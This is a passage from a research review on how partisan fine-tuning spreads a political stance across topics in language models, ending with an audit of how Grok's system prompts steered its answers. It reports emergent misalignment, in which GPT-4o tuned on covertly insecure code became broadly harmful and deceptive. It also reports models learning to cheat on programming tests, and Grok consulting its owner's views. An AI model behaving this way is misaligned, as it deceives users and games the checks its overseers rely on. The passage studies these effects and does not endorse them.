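To test whether the neurons control stance, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They recorded the chosen neurons' activations in a right-tuned model, then inserted them into the starting model while it was writing and changed nothing else. Patching the general neurons moved the starting model to the right across topics. Patching the topic-specific neurons mostly moved its stance on the matching topic, with small shifts on others.

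This is better evidence than the lists, because it shows that the neurons affect what the model writes. But the scoring has a weakness, because the judge model had to label every answer left or right, with no neutral option. If patching garbled some answers and the judge labelled those at random, the score would move towards zero. Llama-3.1-8B started at −0.78 on both race and the economy, so this alone would look like a large shift to the right. Only scores well above zero would rule out this explanation.

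### Freezing the general neurons

Zhang and colleagues then tried to stop the spread with a method called InhibitFT. They tuned the models on right-leaning answers as before, but blocked all changes to the output weights of the general neurons. As a control, they did the same with a randomly chosen set of neurons.

They measured spread by the typical size of the shift on the five topics that were not in the tuning data. With *S* as the stance score from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the spread from topic *t* is

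$$R_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{u \neq t}\left(S_u(\text{tuned on } t) - S_u(\text{starting model})\right)^2}$$

The paper calls this RMSE (root mean square error), although it measures a change and not an error. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Tuned on | Ordinary tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Relative fall with general neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
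| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 20.6% for this model, but that figure is the average fall in points on the scale, 0.207. The fall is about a third of the original spread, so the reported percentage understates the result. The reported percentages for the two Qwen models also match the absolute falls. For Llama-3.2-3B, the paper reports 20.3%, but its table gives an average fall of 0.152, about 40% of the original spread.

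The effect of freezing the general neurons looks real, because it reduced the spread for all six topics in all four models and always worked better than freezing random neurons. But about two-thirds of the spread remained in Llama-3.1-8B, and freezing hardly helped after training on science. Individual results are also noisy. After the model was trained on race, freezing random neurons raised the spread by 0.2, which is as much as freezing the general neurons reduced it on average.

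Freezing more neurons increased the spread, although it should have reduced it further if those neurons carry it. The spread from crime was 0.433 with the cut-off at 5% and 0.703 with the cut-off at 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a looser cut-off separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger set includes every neuron in the smaller one. The original neurons were still frozen, so the stance evidently spread through other parts of the model.

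The claim that InhibitFT preserves "utility" rests on two automatic scores, CoLA for grammar and MNLI for whether an answer is relevant to the question. Neither measures whether the answer is true or whether the model retains its earlier knowledge. The grammar scores are also strangely low, around 0.04 for every version of Llama-3.1-8B on IDEOINST, so small differences between them are hard to interpret. Someone who wanted to use InhibitFT to keep a partisan model truthful would have to test the model's factual accuracy from scratch. They would also have to test the method on left-leaning data, since the published tests tuned models only to the right.

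### A line from liberal to conservative

Other researchers have found shared internal representations of politics in models without any partisan tuning. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open chatbots to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians. They trained a probe on each attention head to predict the politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale calculated from votes in Congress. For Llama-2-7B, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the politicians' actual positions, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the positions.

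The probes also predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models wrote as those outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. They had not been trained on news outlets. Pushing the activations along the probes' direction made essays on nine issues more liberal or more conservative. The effect was strongest on immigration and abortion, and weaker on free speech and trust in science.

So these models seem to place speakers on a single political scale that covers many issues. If tuning a model on the topic of guns moves it along this scale, its answers on abortion will move too.

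Kim and colleagues found the most informative attention heads mainly in the middle layers, and interventions in the later layers had almost no effect, but Zhang and colleagues found political neurons mostly in the topmost layers. The two projects examined different components of different models, so both may be right. Or the middle layers may determine the political position and the top layers put it into words. Two models that write opposite answers would then differ most near the top, regardless of which layers caused the disagreement.

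Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a similar direction in Llama-3.1-8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Tam pushed the model's activations along that direction while it completed 150 prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer coverage for everyone when pushed left, and with the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right.

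Some answers with no explicit political content also changed. When asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa after a push to the right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not change. Graham and colleagues' economics answers had a similarly selective effect.

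The steered model also attributed statements to real people from the matching camp, but Tam found no evidence that they had made them. In one case, when steered to the right, it quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks on a tax increase of 20–30%. If partisan tuning moves a model along the same direction, it could encourage invented sources even when the training data contain none. But the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan component, so steering to one side can't be the only cause.

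Steering wasn't fully reliable. The model still argued against repealing Obamacare after being steered to the right, and some answers kept a clear slant after the partisan component was removed. One reason may be that the direction combines several separate things. Tam broke it into smaller features, and several of the most influential responded to recognisable themes, such as voting rights, in tweets from a single party. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue more generally, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that a single political axis can confuse different concepts, and they use several dimensions.

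### The speaker behind the training data

The best evidence that models infer a persona comes from outside politics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

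As a control, they trained another model on the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. That model did not become broadly harmful. Since the code was identical, the difference apparently came from what supplying it implied about the assistant, which was malice when it gave the user dangerous code secretly and helpfulness when it provided the code for a class.

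Betley and colleagues also describe later work by other researchers, who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened the feature, which became active on unrelated questions. The insecure-code models differed markedly from the controls on TruthfulQA and were more willing to deceive.

A persona need not be malicious. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper that Terry summarises, reports that training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it behave more generally as if it were living then. Using those names is harmless, but it is strong evidence about who is writing. Right-leaning answers on capital gains tax might work in the same way, since a model has learned from its training text what else people with such views tend to believe.

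In Terry's own sports experiment, the Southern and coastal models changed in much the same way. A defender of the persona account could reply that both models inferred the same persona, someone who answers personal questions with blunt opinions. That may be true, but if the account can explain both similar and different changes, it is too flexible to predict which will occur.

Betley and colleagues' control would make a much better test for politics. A researcher could tune two copies of a model on the same right-leaning answers about guns. In the first copy's training data, users ask neutral questions such as "Should the government ban assault weapons?" In the second's, they ask for the conservative case against a ban. If a latent persona drives the spread, the stance should spread less in the second copy, because its data show an assistant doing as it was asked. If the spread depends only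 on the content of the answers, the request should make little difference.

### One explanation or two?

The persona and shared-machinery explanations can both be true. If a model imitates a conservative, its activations must represent that conservative, and the probes may be detecting this representation. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on statements by named politicians, and Tam used tweets labelled by the author's party, so both found directions that distinguish speakers. Changing the imagined speaker also changed the stance. On this view, the persona is what the model has inferred, and the shared machinery is how it stores that inference.

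An experiment could still distinguish shared machinery from an inferred persona. The simplest version of shared machinery is a single scale from left to right, while a persona can combine views from both ends. Suppose a researcher tunes a model on answers that oppose both abortion and the death penalty, as many Catholics do. On a single scale, the push to the right on abortion and the push to the left on the death penalty would roughly cancel out, so the model's answers on other issues would change little. If the model inferred a Catholic speaker, it should move to the right on euthanasia and to the left on aid for the poor. The experiment would need only a few hundred training answers.

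The choice matters for remedies, because a method that protects one scale might fail if a model can represent many kinds of political speaker. That could be one reason freezing the general neurons left so much of the spread in place.

### Comparing the remedies

No published experiment compares the main remedies on the same political model. The table sets out what researchers have tested separately.

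| Remedy | Effect on spread | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze general political neurons | Fell by roughly 33–40% on average | Needs open weights and 12 extra tuned models; facts untested |
| Mix in generic data | Helped in one study, much less in another | Cheap, but may also weaken the intended stance |
| Train only the last few layers | Less for unsafe advice, no change for flattery | Needs open weights; no political test |
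| Write the answers in an assistant-like tone | Polite academic answers still spread widely | Almost free, but no evidence that it works |
| Penalise changes to the default persona | Confined trained habits to one prompt | No political test |
| Use a role prompt and leave the weights alone | Ends when the prompt is removed | Model may drop the role or act out a caricature |

Freezing neurons has the most direct evidence, but it requires a lot of extra training. Finding the neurons took a left-tuned and a right-tuned model for each of six topics before the main training could begin. A company that adapts a model through a commercial service usually can't use this method, because it has no access to the weights.

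Mixing generic examples into the data is much simpler. Outside politics, Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before broad misalignment appeared. Political stances seem harder to contain, since Chen and colleagues found substantial spillover even when generic data far outnumbered partisan answers. The starting model's own answers about *other* political issues might work better than general programming questions. They would directly train the model to keep its existing views on those issues, such as abortion, but only the ones the developer thought to include.

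Gentler training is an obvious alternative, but it probably gains little. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tuned five models on narrow sets of unsafe or flattering answers, with many different training settings. Let *p* be how often a model shows the behaviour on the subject it trained on, and *q* how often it does so on another subject. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

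$$z(q) \approx \alpha + \beta\, z(p)$$

The function *z* is the one in the formula for discernment. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that shows the behaviour 84% of the time on the trained subject will show it about 54% of the time on the other. Milder training might reduce these rates to 50% and 31%. The spread is smaller, but only because the model has learned less of what the developer wanted. This is another reason to compare models at equal shift.

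When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe advice spread less at the same level of learning, provided the model had learned the behaviour well. Flattery spread just as much whichever layers they trained. A political stance might behave like either, and it would take little compute to find out by training only the last layers on IDEOINST. The result for unsafe advice is in some tension with InhibitFT, which reduced spread by freezing neurons mostly in the top layers, leaving more of the learning to the rest of the network.

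The stance in Graham and colleagues' economics answers spread even though the answers were dry and academic. An assistant-like tone may therefore not prevent the spread, even if a persona causes it and calm, polite answers sound less like an activist's. The tone may even make the spread worse.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that trained habits spread because a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour even when a prompt assigns another role. They trained 120 models to pick up habits such as mentioning goblins or cheating on programming tests, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). They then checked whether the habit appeared under other prompts.

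Habits learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under prompts that put the model in a more unusual state tended to stay narrow. The correlation between distance from the default state and narrowness was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did to the default, habits it later learned under the playful prompt spread more broadly. Training a model on partisan answers in the assistant's usual voice may therefore change the persona it uses everywhere.

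This suggests tuning the model under a distinctive prompt, such as "You are the spokesperson for the Gun Owners' League", and using that prompt only when someone wants partisan answers. Zhao and colleagues also propose a training penalty for changing the model's word probabilities under a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, it cut cheating on programming tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, while keeping the accuracy gains. That is an excellent result for an unwanted habit, but a campaign would want the stance to survive under its own prompt. Both methods also confine a habit to a prompt rather than a topic, so they might keep the ordinary assistant neutral while the spokesperson's stance still spread from guns to abortion.

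Persona vectors could help developers edit the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers can derive such a vector, which is a direction in a model's activations, from a plain description of a character trait. They can then measure how far each training example departs from the model's normal behaviour along that direction. A developer could describe a "conservative activist", score every answer about guns, and rewrite those that most strongly suggest an activist while keeping their position on guns. This might catch signals that a search for political keywords would miss, though nobody seems to have tried it on partisan data.

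A role prompt doesn't change the model permanently, but the stance may still spread to other topics within the conversation. Bang and colleagues found that models playing survey respondents exaggerated the links between issues, and telling a model to be a conservative openly invites it to adopt the full set of conservative views. Telling it to argue against gun control and answer everything else as usual gives it less reason to do so.

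Zhao and colleagues' results also show the limits of prompts. An ordinary model accepted 76% of harmful requests when instructed to accept them. After it was trained to accept such requests without any instruction, it accepted all of them, and it still accepted 26% when given a safety instruction. A prompt can therefore change a model's behavior a lot without fully overriding its defaults, and it may not be enough to make a partisan-tuned model neutral again.

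## Finding the cause of a loss: ideology, poor data or tuning itself

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether partisan tuning makes a model worse at reasoning. Korver and colleagues reported lower logic scores after tuning. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* gives arithmetic scores for nine slanted versions of GPT-4.1, none more than a point below the starting model's.

The conflict is narrower than it looks, because only the right-tuned Mistral's logic score fell by clearly more than chance could explain. But that model then scored about as well as guessing would, and anyone who wants to build a partisan model will want to know whether the ideology caused the drop.

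### What differed between the two studies

| | Korver and colleagues | Graham and colleagues (economics models) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | GPT-4.1, a commercial model of undisclosed size |
| Training data | 2,300 to 2,800 preference pairs that grew out of social media posts | 200 economics questions with academic answers |
| Method | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
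| Test | Two multiple-choice logic subjects from MMLU | GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems |
| Starting score | 51–61% | 94.6% |
| Neutral control | None | Balanced economics answers |

The choice of camp can't explain the gap, since both studies tuned models in both directions. Almost everything else could.

Small models do seem more easily damaged by tuning. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found a clear loss on MMLU only in the smallest model, Llama-8B. Its GSM8K score held up, so a researcher who tested it only on GSM8K would have reported no damage. The choice of benchmark could therefore produce a conflict like this one even if the political content of the training had no effect.

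GSM8K is also an easy test for GPT-4.1, so the model might lose some ability before it starts to miss school arithmetic problems. If Graham and colleagues used all 1,319 test problems, the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 0.9 points. Chance alone could then produce changes of a point in either direction, and the test could reliably detect only losses of 2.5 points or more.

A first step would be to swap the tests, which requires no new training. Korver and colleagues could run their four tuned models on GSM8K, and Graham and colleagues could run theirs on the logic subjects. If the right-tuned Mistral also failed at arithmetic, the damage would be general. If the right-tuned GPT-4.1 lost several points on logic, that would mean GSM8K had failed to detect the problem. Tuning Mistral-7B on the 200 economics answers would then help to show whether the loss came from the model's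 fragility or the quality of the data.

### Five checks and what to expect from each

A researcher can use five checks to look for the cause of a loss. It makes sense to check the answer format first, because a model that has stopped giving usable answers will make the other four checks hard to interpret. The researcher can compare the probabilities of the options and also put a few solved questions in the prompt. If the score recovers, the model still had the ability.

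The next step should be to compare the opposed models by both the number and the direction of their errors. The neutral control then shows how much loss any tuning of this kind would have caused.

The fourth check is to remove the false claims from the training data and keep the slant. Deleting the answers that contain them would also reduce the amount of slanted data, so an editor should replace each false claim with a true one that supports the same side. For example, if an answer opposes a carbon tax by claiming that no country has tried one, the editor could write instead that the tax raises heating bills. The new answer should be about as long and as confident as the old one.

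Last, the researcher varies the dose by testing copies saved during training. These are the results to expect if a single cause is at work:

| Check | Ideology itself | False claims in the data | Tuning itself | Broken answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without relying on the format | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss mostly disappears |
| Compare the camps | Each model errs in favour of its own camp | The model with more false data loses more | Similar losses, no political pattern | Losses on any task that needs the format |
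| Neutral control | No loss | No loss | Similar loss | Similar loss if it learned the same style |
| Replace false claims, keep the slant | Loss remains | Loss shrinks | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Vary the dose | Loss grows with the stance | Loss grows with the number of false claims | Loss grows with training, in the control too | Unusable answers grow with training, in the control too |

Causes can also combine. To separate slant from falsehood properly, a researcher needs four models: balanced or partisan answers, each with and without false claims. These invented figures show the points of accuracy that each model loses:

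| Training answers | All true | Some false |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 9 |
| Partisan | 3 | 14 |

Slant alone lowers the score by 1 point here, and falsehood alone lowers it by 7. Together they lower it by 12 points compared with balanced, true answers, so 4 points come from the combination. This could happen if a partisan model learned false claims more readily when they suited its camp. Researchers who tested only the partisan, partly false model would find a loss of 14 points and could attribute all of it to ideology.

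### Applying the checks to the published figures

| Check | Korver: logic | Korver: political facts | Graham: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Not reported | Not reported | Little need, as the slanted models scored about 94–96% |
| Opposed camps | Done, with conflicting results | Done, on short and unbalanced tests | Done, no clear loss on either side |
| Neutral control | Not done | Not done | Done, no loss |
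| False claims replaced | Not done | Not done | Only by comparing different subjects |
| Dose | Not done | Not done | Varied on another model, for stance only |

The logic scores only allow a comparison between camps. The uneven results don't fit ideology alone, but without a control or a second training run, the data and the training process remain equally plausible causes. Korver and colleagues blamed the data but couldn't test this, because all their tuned models used data from a single source.

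Graham and colleagues come closer to the four-model design. They train on balanced answers, slanted but defensible answers, and falsehoods about food safety without political slant. Only the falsehoods clearly damaged arithmetic. The study does not include partisan answers with a known share of falsehoods.

They suggest that the food-safety model lost arithmetic ability because its ideological shift was so severe. Another of their models makes this doubtful. They tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country to hip-hop. Musical preferences can't be false, so this is about as pure a test of persona without misinformation as anyone has published. The tuned model gave extreme answers to 51% of open questions about social groups and similar topics, not far from the food-safety model's 69%. Yet it scored 95.5% on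 the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, slightly above the starting model.

The link between false claims about food and worse arithmetic is less obvious. The speaker in the training answers disparages measurement ("I trust my senses over thermometers"), and a model that imitates this speaker might skip the working in a word problem. Reading 50 of the model's wrong answers would show whether it miscalculated or skipped the calculation.

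In the same project, right-leaning tuning lowered the score on prompts about delusions and dangerous plans in one case and raised it in another. Higher scores mean firmer pushback, and the starting model scored 0.74. After tuning on practical finance questions, the right-leaning version scored 0.51, the balanced one 0.67 and the left-leaning one 0.73. Compared with the other two versions, the right-leaning model's loss looks like an effect of right-wing slant, but tuning on right-leaning academic answers raised the score to 0.82. The style or subject of the finance answers therefore probably mattered too, or else one of the two results is luck.

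### Catastrophic forgetting and what adapters change

Tuning itself can damage a model's existing abilities through catastrophic forgetting, because old and new abilities depend on the same weights. A training run on answers about gun control rewards the model only for producing those answers. If a change in the weights improves those answers but ruins long division, nothing in the run corrects it. DPO keeps the model close to a reference copy, but it compares the two only on the training data, which contain no long division.

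Low-rank adapters reduce this risk without removing it. An adapter can push each layer's output in only a few directions (eight, if the rank is 8), which leaves fewer ways to disturb old abilities. It doesn't limit how hard the model is pushed in those directions. Let *W*₀ be the frozen weights of a layer, *BA* the product of the adapter's two thin matrices, and *s* a number that sets the adapter's strength:

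$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

Let *L* be the model's loss on an old task, a measure of its error. If the starting model is already about as good at the task as small changes of its weights could make it, a weak adapter raises the loss by roughly

$$L(s) - L(0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,s^2$$

Here *k* measures how sensitive the old task is to a change in the adapter's direction. Because the damage grows with the square of *s*, running the adapter at half strength causes only a quarter of the damage, so a loss of 8 points would fall to about 2. If the stance moves in proportion to *s*, half the change in stance would remain. The formula holds only for small changes, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that scores close to guessing.

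A researcher who has the adapter can also run a quick version of the dose check by setting *s* to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and testing each version without further training. Setting *s* to 0 restores the starting model exactly, so the forgetting is reversible as long as the developer stores the adapter separately.

Recent evidence suggests that whether training uses an adapter matters less than the choice of model and training settings. Ibrahim and colleagues used rank-8 adapters for their four open models, and Llama-8B still got worse on MMLU. GPT-4o had no noticeable loss, although they write that OpenAI's service retrains all of its weights. The comparison is rough because the models differ in much more than the tuning method.

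The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be a likelier cause. Ibrahim and colleagues used 0.00001 for the open models. PoliTune used thirty times that rate, which Korver and colleagues presumably kept, and Terry used twenty times that rate for his two sports models. Both of Terry's models became less coherent, whereas the untuned Qwen2.5-32B almost always justified its political ratings sensibly. The two tuned models had learned opposed preferences but broke down in similar ways, so ideology is an unlikely cause. Terry's result also shows that a model with 32 billion parameters can still become less coherent when tuned.

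These projects used different methods and amounts of data, so their learning rates aren't strictly comparable. The right-tuned Llama also kept its logic score under the PoliTune recipe. Still, a simple test would be to retrain the right-tuned Mistral at a tenth of the learning rate until its stance had moved as far as before. If its logic score returned to about 50%, its political stance could be ruled out as the cause of the loss.

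Larger adapters also spread a stance more widely. When Graham and colleagues doubled the rank from 32 to 64 on Gemma-3 12B, the average shift on other subjects grew from −0.020 to −0.039 for right-leaning economics answers and from +0.060 to +0.087 for left-leaning ones. They don't give arithmetic scores for these versions, so the result doesn't show whether the larger adapter caused more forgetting.

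### Partisan pretraining, warmth and persuasion

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) provided earlier evidence that political training data affect a model's judgement, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They measured the social and economic leanings of language models, then trained hate-speech and misinformation detectors on top of politically biased ones. The models reinforced the polarisation in their pretraining text and passed social biases on to the detectors.

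This shows that politics in training text can affect a separate task, including one that concerns truth. The result carries over only loosely to today's partisan chatbots, which make their own claims instead of labeling other people's text as a detector does. Feng and colleagues were also studying fairness, and a detector can treat groups unequally without becoming less accurate overall.

The warmth experiment is a closer match, because the researchers changed a model's voice and tried to keep the facts fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked the warm models up to 500 questions from each of four sets. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages.)

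Besides using a cold-tuned control, they checked two other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, which is evidence against a general loss of safeguards. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

However, truthfulness and benchmark performance were measured under different conditions. The models answered the factual questions in free text at a sampling temperature of 0.8, but MMLU and GSM8K at 0.2. The extra randomness could have exposed a weakness that did not show up in the benchmark scores. Running MMLU as free text at 0.8 would show whether it did.

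Fact-checking the training answers may not be enough in partisan tuning. Graham and colleagues found something similar when they tuned a model on 50 pieces of sales advice for food supplements, in which every claim had research support. The tuned model scored 95.5% on GSM8K, but its score for pushing back against delusions and dangerous plans fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In both cases, training on a particular voice seems to have made the model less willing to contradict people, even though the researchers had tried to keep false claims out of the data.

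Training a model to be warm can cause errors on any subject, because the model may avoid answers that would disappoint the user. Training it to sound partisan shouldn't affect what it says about a drug's side effects, so losses from ideology should cluster around political facts. They might also depend on what the user says. When users stated a false belief, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points. A test of a partisan model should therefore include some questions with a false belief from each camp attached, to see whether the model corrects the opposing camp's false beliefs but not its own camp's.

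Training a model to persuade is even closer to what a campaign would want. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

The prompting result helps identify the cause of a loss because a prompt changes no weights and so can't cause forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that instructions to be warm raised error rates, though less consistently than tuning did. If a role prompt reproduces half of a tuned model's loss when both express equally strong political stances, forgetting probably doesn't explain that half.

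The persuasion experiments compared more persuasive models with less persuasive ones, not partisan models with neutral ones, so they don't show that taking a side makes a model less accurate. A model trained to argue forcefully for both sides might lose just as much accuracy. Partisan training data usually consist of forceful arguments, so a partisan model may well become less accurate for that reason. To separate the effect of partisanship from the effect of forceful argument, the neutral control should learn from equally forceful arguments split evenly between the camps.

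### The case for and against a cost from ideology itself

The most direct support for a loss caused by ideology comes from models assigned a persona. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on tasks from psychology. Assigned personas made them up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate scientific evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer fit the persona's politics.

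That second result is hard to explain by general damage to the model, because a model that had become bad with numbers should misread the evidence whichever side the evidence favoured. Ideology should produce this pattern, and prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed. Together with the warmth experiment, this supports the idea that training a model on a voice also teaches it habits of judgement, even if every training sentence is true.

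But both figures are maximums, and role prompts can produce caricatures that tuning may avoid. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern in a mirror pair trained on checked facts.

The first argument against ideology as the cause is that the best-controlled political tuning did no visible harm to arithmetic, whichever political direction it took. The broken Mistral model's failure has several more ordinary explanations, and the sports models broke down without any political slant. Models have also lost accuracy after being trained on false data or trained to be warm or persuasive, none of which requires a political stance. On this view, a developer who checked the facts, trained gently and kept the tone calm would get a partisan model as truthful as the one they started with.

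For general capability, the case against ideology as the cause of a loss is clearly stronger than the case for it. There is no good reason to expect that training a model to oppose a carbon tax would make it worse at logic, and no experiment with adequate controls suggests that it does. For political facts the question is still open, because the well-controlled studies didn't test them and the study that did had no neutral control.

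Even a confirmed loss of truthfulness would not mean that one side's principles imply falsehoods, because the loss would come from associations in the pretraining text. Tuning a model in German to favor lower taxes might therefore introduce different or fewer errors than the same tuning in American English, because the model would draw on its associations with German politics.

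## Auditing a chatbot sold as truth-seeking: the case of Grok

An outsider who audits a commercial chatbot has only the finished product, which may change from week to week, whereas a researcher who tunes a model can compare it with its starting model and a neutral control. Grok is an obvious test case because its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), sells it as unusually truthful, and there is good evidence that the company has also steered Grok's politics.

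### From TruthGPT to "maximum truth"

In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth above all else. He argued that training a model to be politically correct amounts to training it to be untruthful. xAI released Grok later that year.

By March 2026 the claim had grown, with a spokesperson telling Fox News that Grok 4.20 was the only AI that wasn't "woke" and was "engineered to pursue maximum truth". Musk promoted it with screenshots of four chatbots answering the same questions. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Asked whether Donald Trump is racist, Grok answered no and the other three did not give a one-word answer.

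These examples show that Grok is blunter than its rivals, but they don't show that it is more accurate. Historians can check which treaties the United States broke, but whether the land is therefore "stolen" is partly a moral judgement. Musk's complaint about hedging has some merit, since a chatbot that called it debatable whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people. Testing the complaint fairly requires questions with checkable answers.

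### Steering Grok through its instructions

Most of the documented steering happened through Grok's system prompt. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub.

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, Grok's prompt included instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) describes an answer from that week in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

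Then Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*.

Grok 4, a newer model, sometimes searched X, Musk's social network, for his opinions before answering a controversial question. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said that when a user asked the model what it "thought", it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. The company added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". It also said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

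If xAI's accounts are right, these failures had different causes. The "white genocide" posts came from an instruction, so deleting it stopped them. The habit of consulting Musk sounds more like the result of a learned idea of who the model was supposed to be, much like the latent personas that tuning can produce, and the new instruction counteracted it without removing it. The surname came from live search, through which Grok found material about its earlier scandal and used it in its answer. An auditor who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling these causes apart.

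### Musk's plans for the training data

Changes to training are much harder to document. In June 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use a future version of Grok to rewrite all of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true. xAI has since launched an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which looks like a partial attempt at such a rewrite, but it doesn't show what data xAI used to train later versions of Grok.

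Having Grok edit the training text could remove real errors, but it could also spread Grok's own, because its judgments would determine what gets corrected. Suppose Grok leaves in 20% of the false claims that suit one political camp and 5% of those that suit the other. If the original text contained equal numbers of both, the edited version would contain four times as many false claims that suit the first camp as the second. The next model would learn from that text, and users couldn't undo the effect by changing a prompt.

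### Replaying old system prompts

In 2025, the New York Times tested how Grok's system prompt, the instructions xAI gives it, affected its answers to political questions. Reporters asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface that lets other software query a model, and repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With a prompt from May, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

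FlowingData quotes the main result, which is that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The count alone is weak evidence of an overall shift. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. How far the answers moved also matters, and some changed completely. On 8 July, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff".

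The reporters also tested a business version without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So the slant in the public version seems to have come mainly from the instructions, at least in mid-2025 and on these questions.

The question about violence is the most interesting one for truthfulness because part of the answer can be checked. Several studies support Grok's earlier claim that right-wing attacks tend to be deadlier. The later answer counted incidents instead of deaths, so it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, but it would give a reader the opposite impression. An accuracy score would not detect this kind of one-sidedness.

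### Thirty questions in thirty words

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions with personalisation off and answers limited to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok 4.3 made only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33%, and both in 27%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 80%, 3% and 17%.

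These percentages fit 30 questions per model, which would give Grok 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. If the two kinds were equally likely, a gap of at least two answers would occur by chance more than 80% of the time. The test therefore doesn't support headlines that Grok leaned left, though it does support the claim that Grok was more mixed than GPT-5.5, which gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer.

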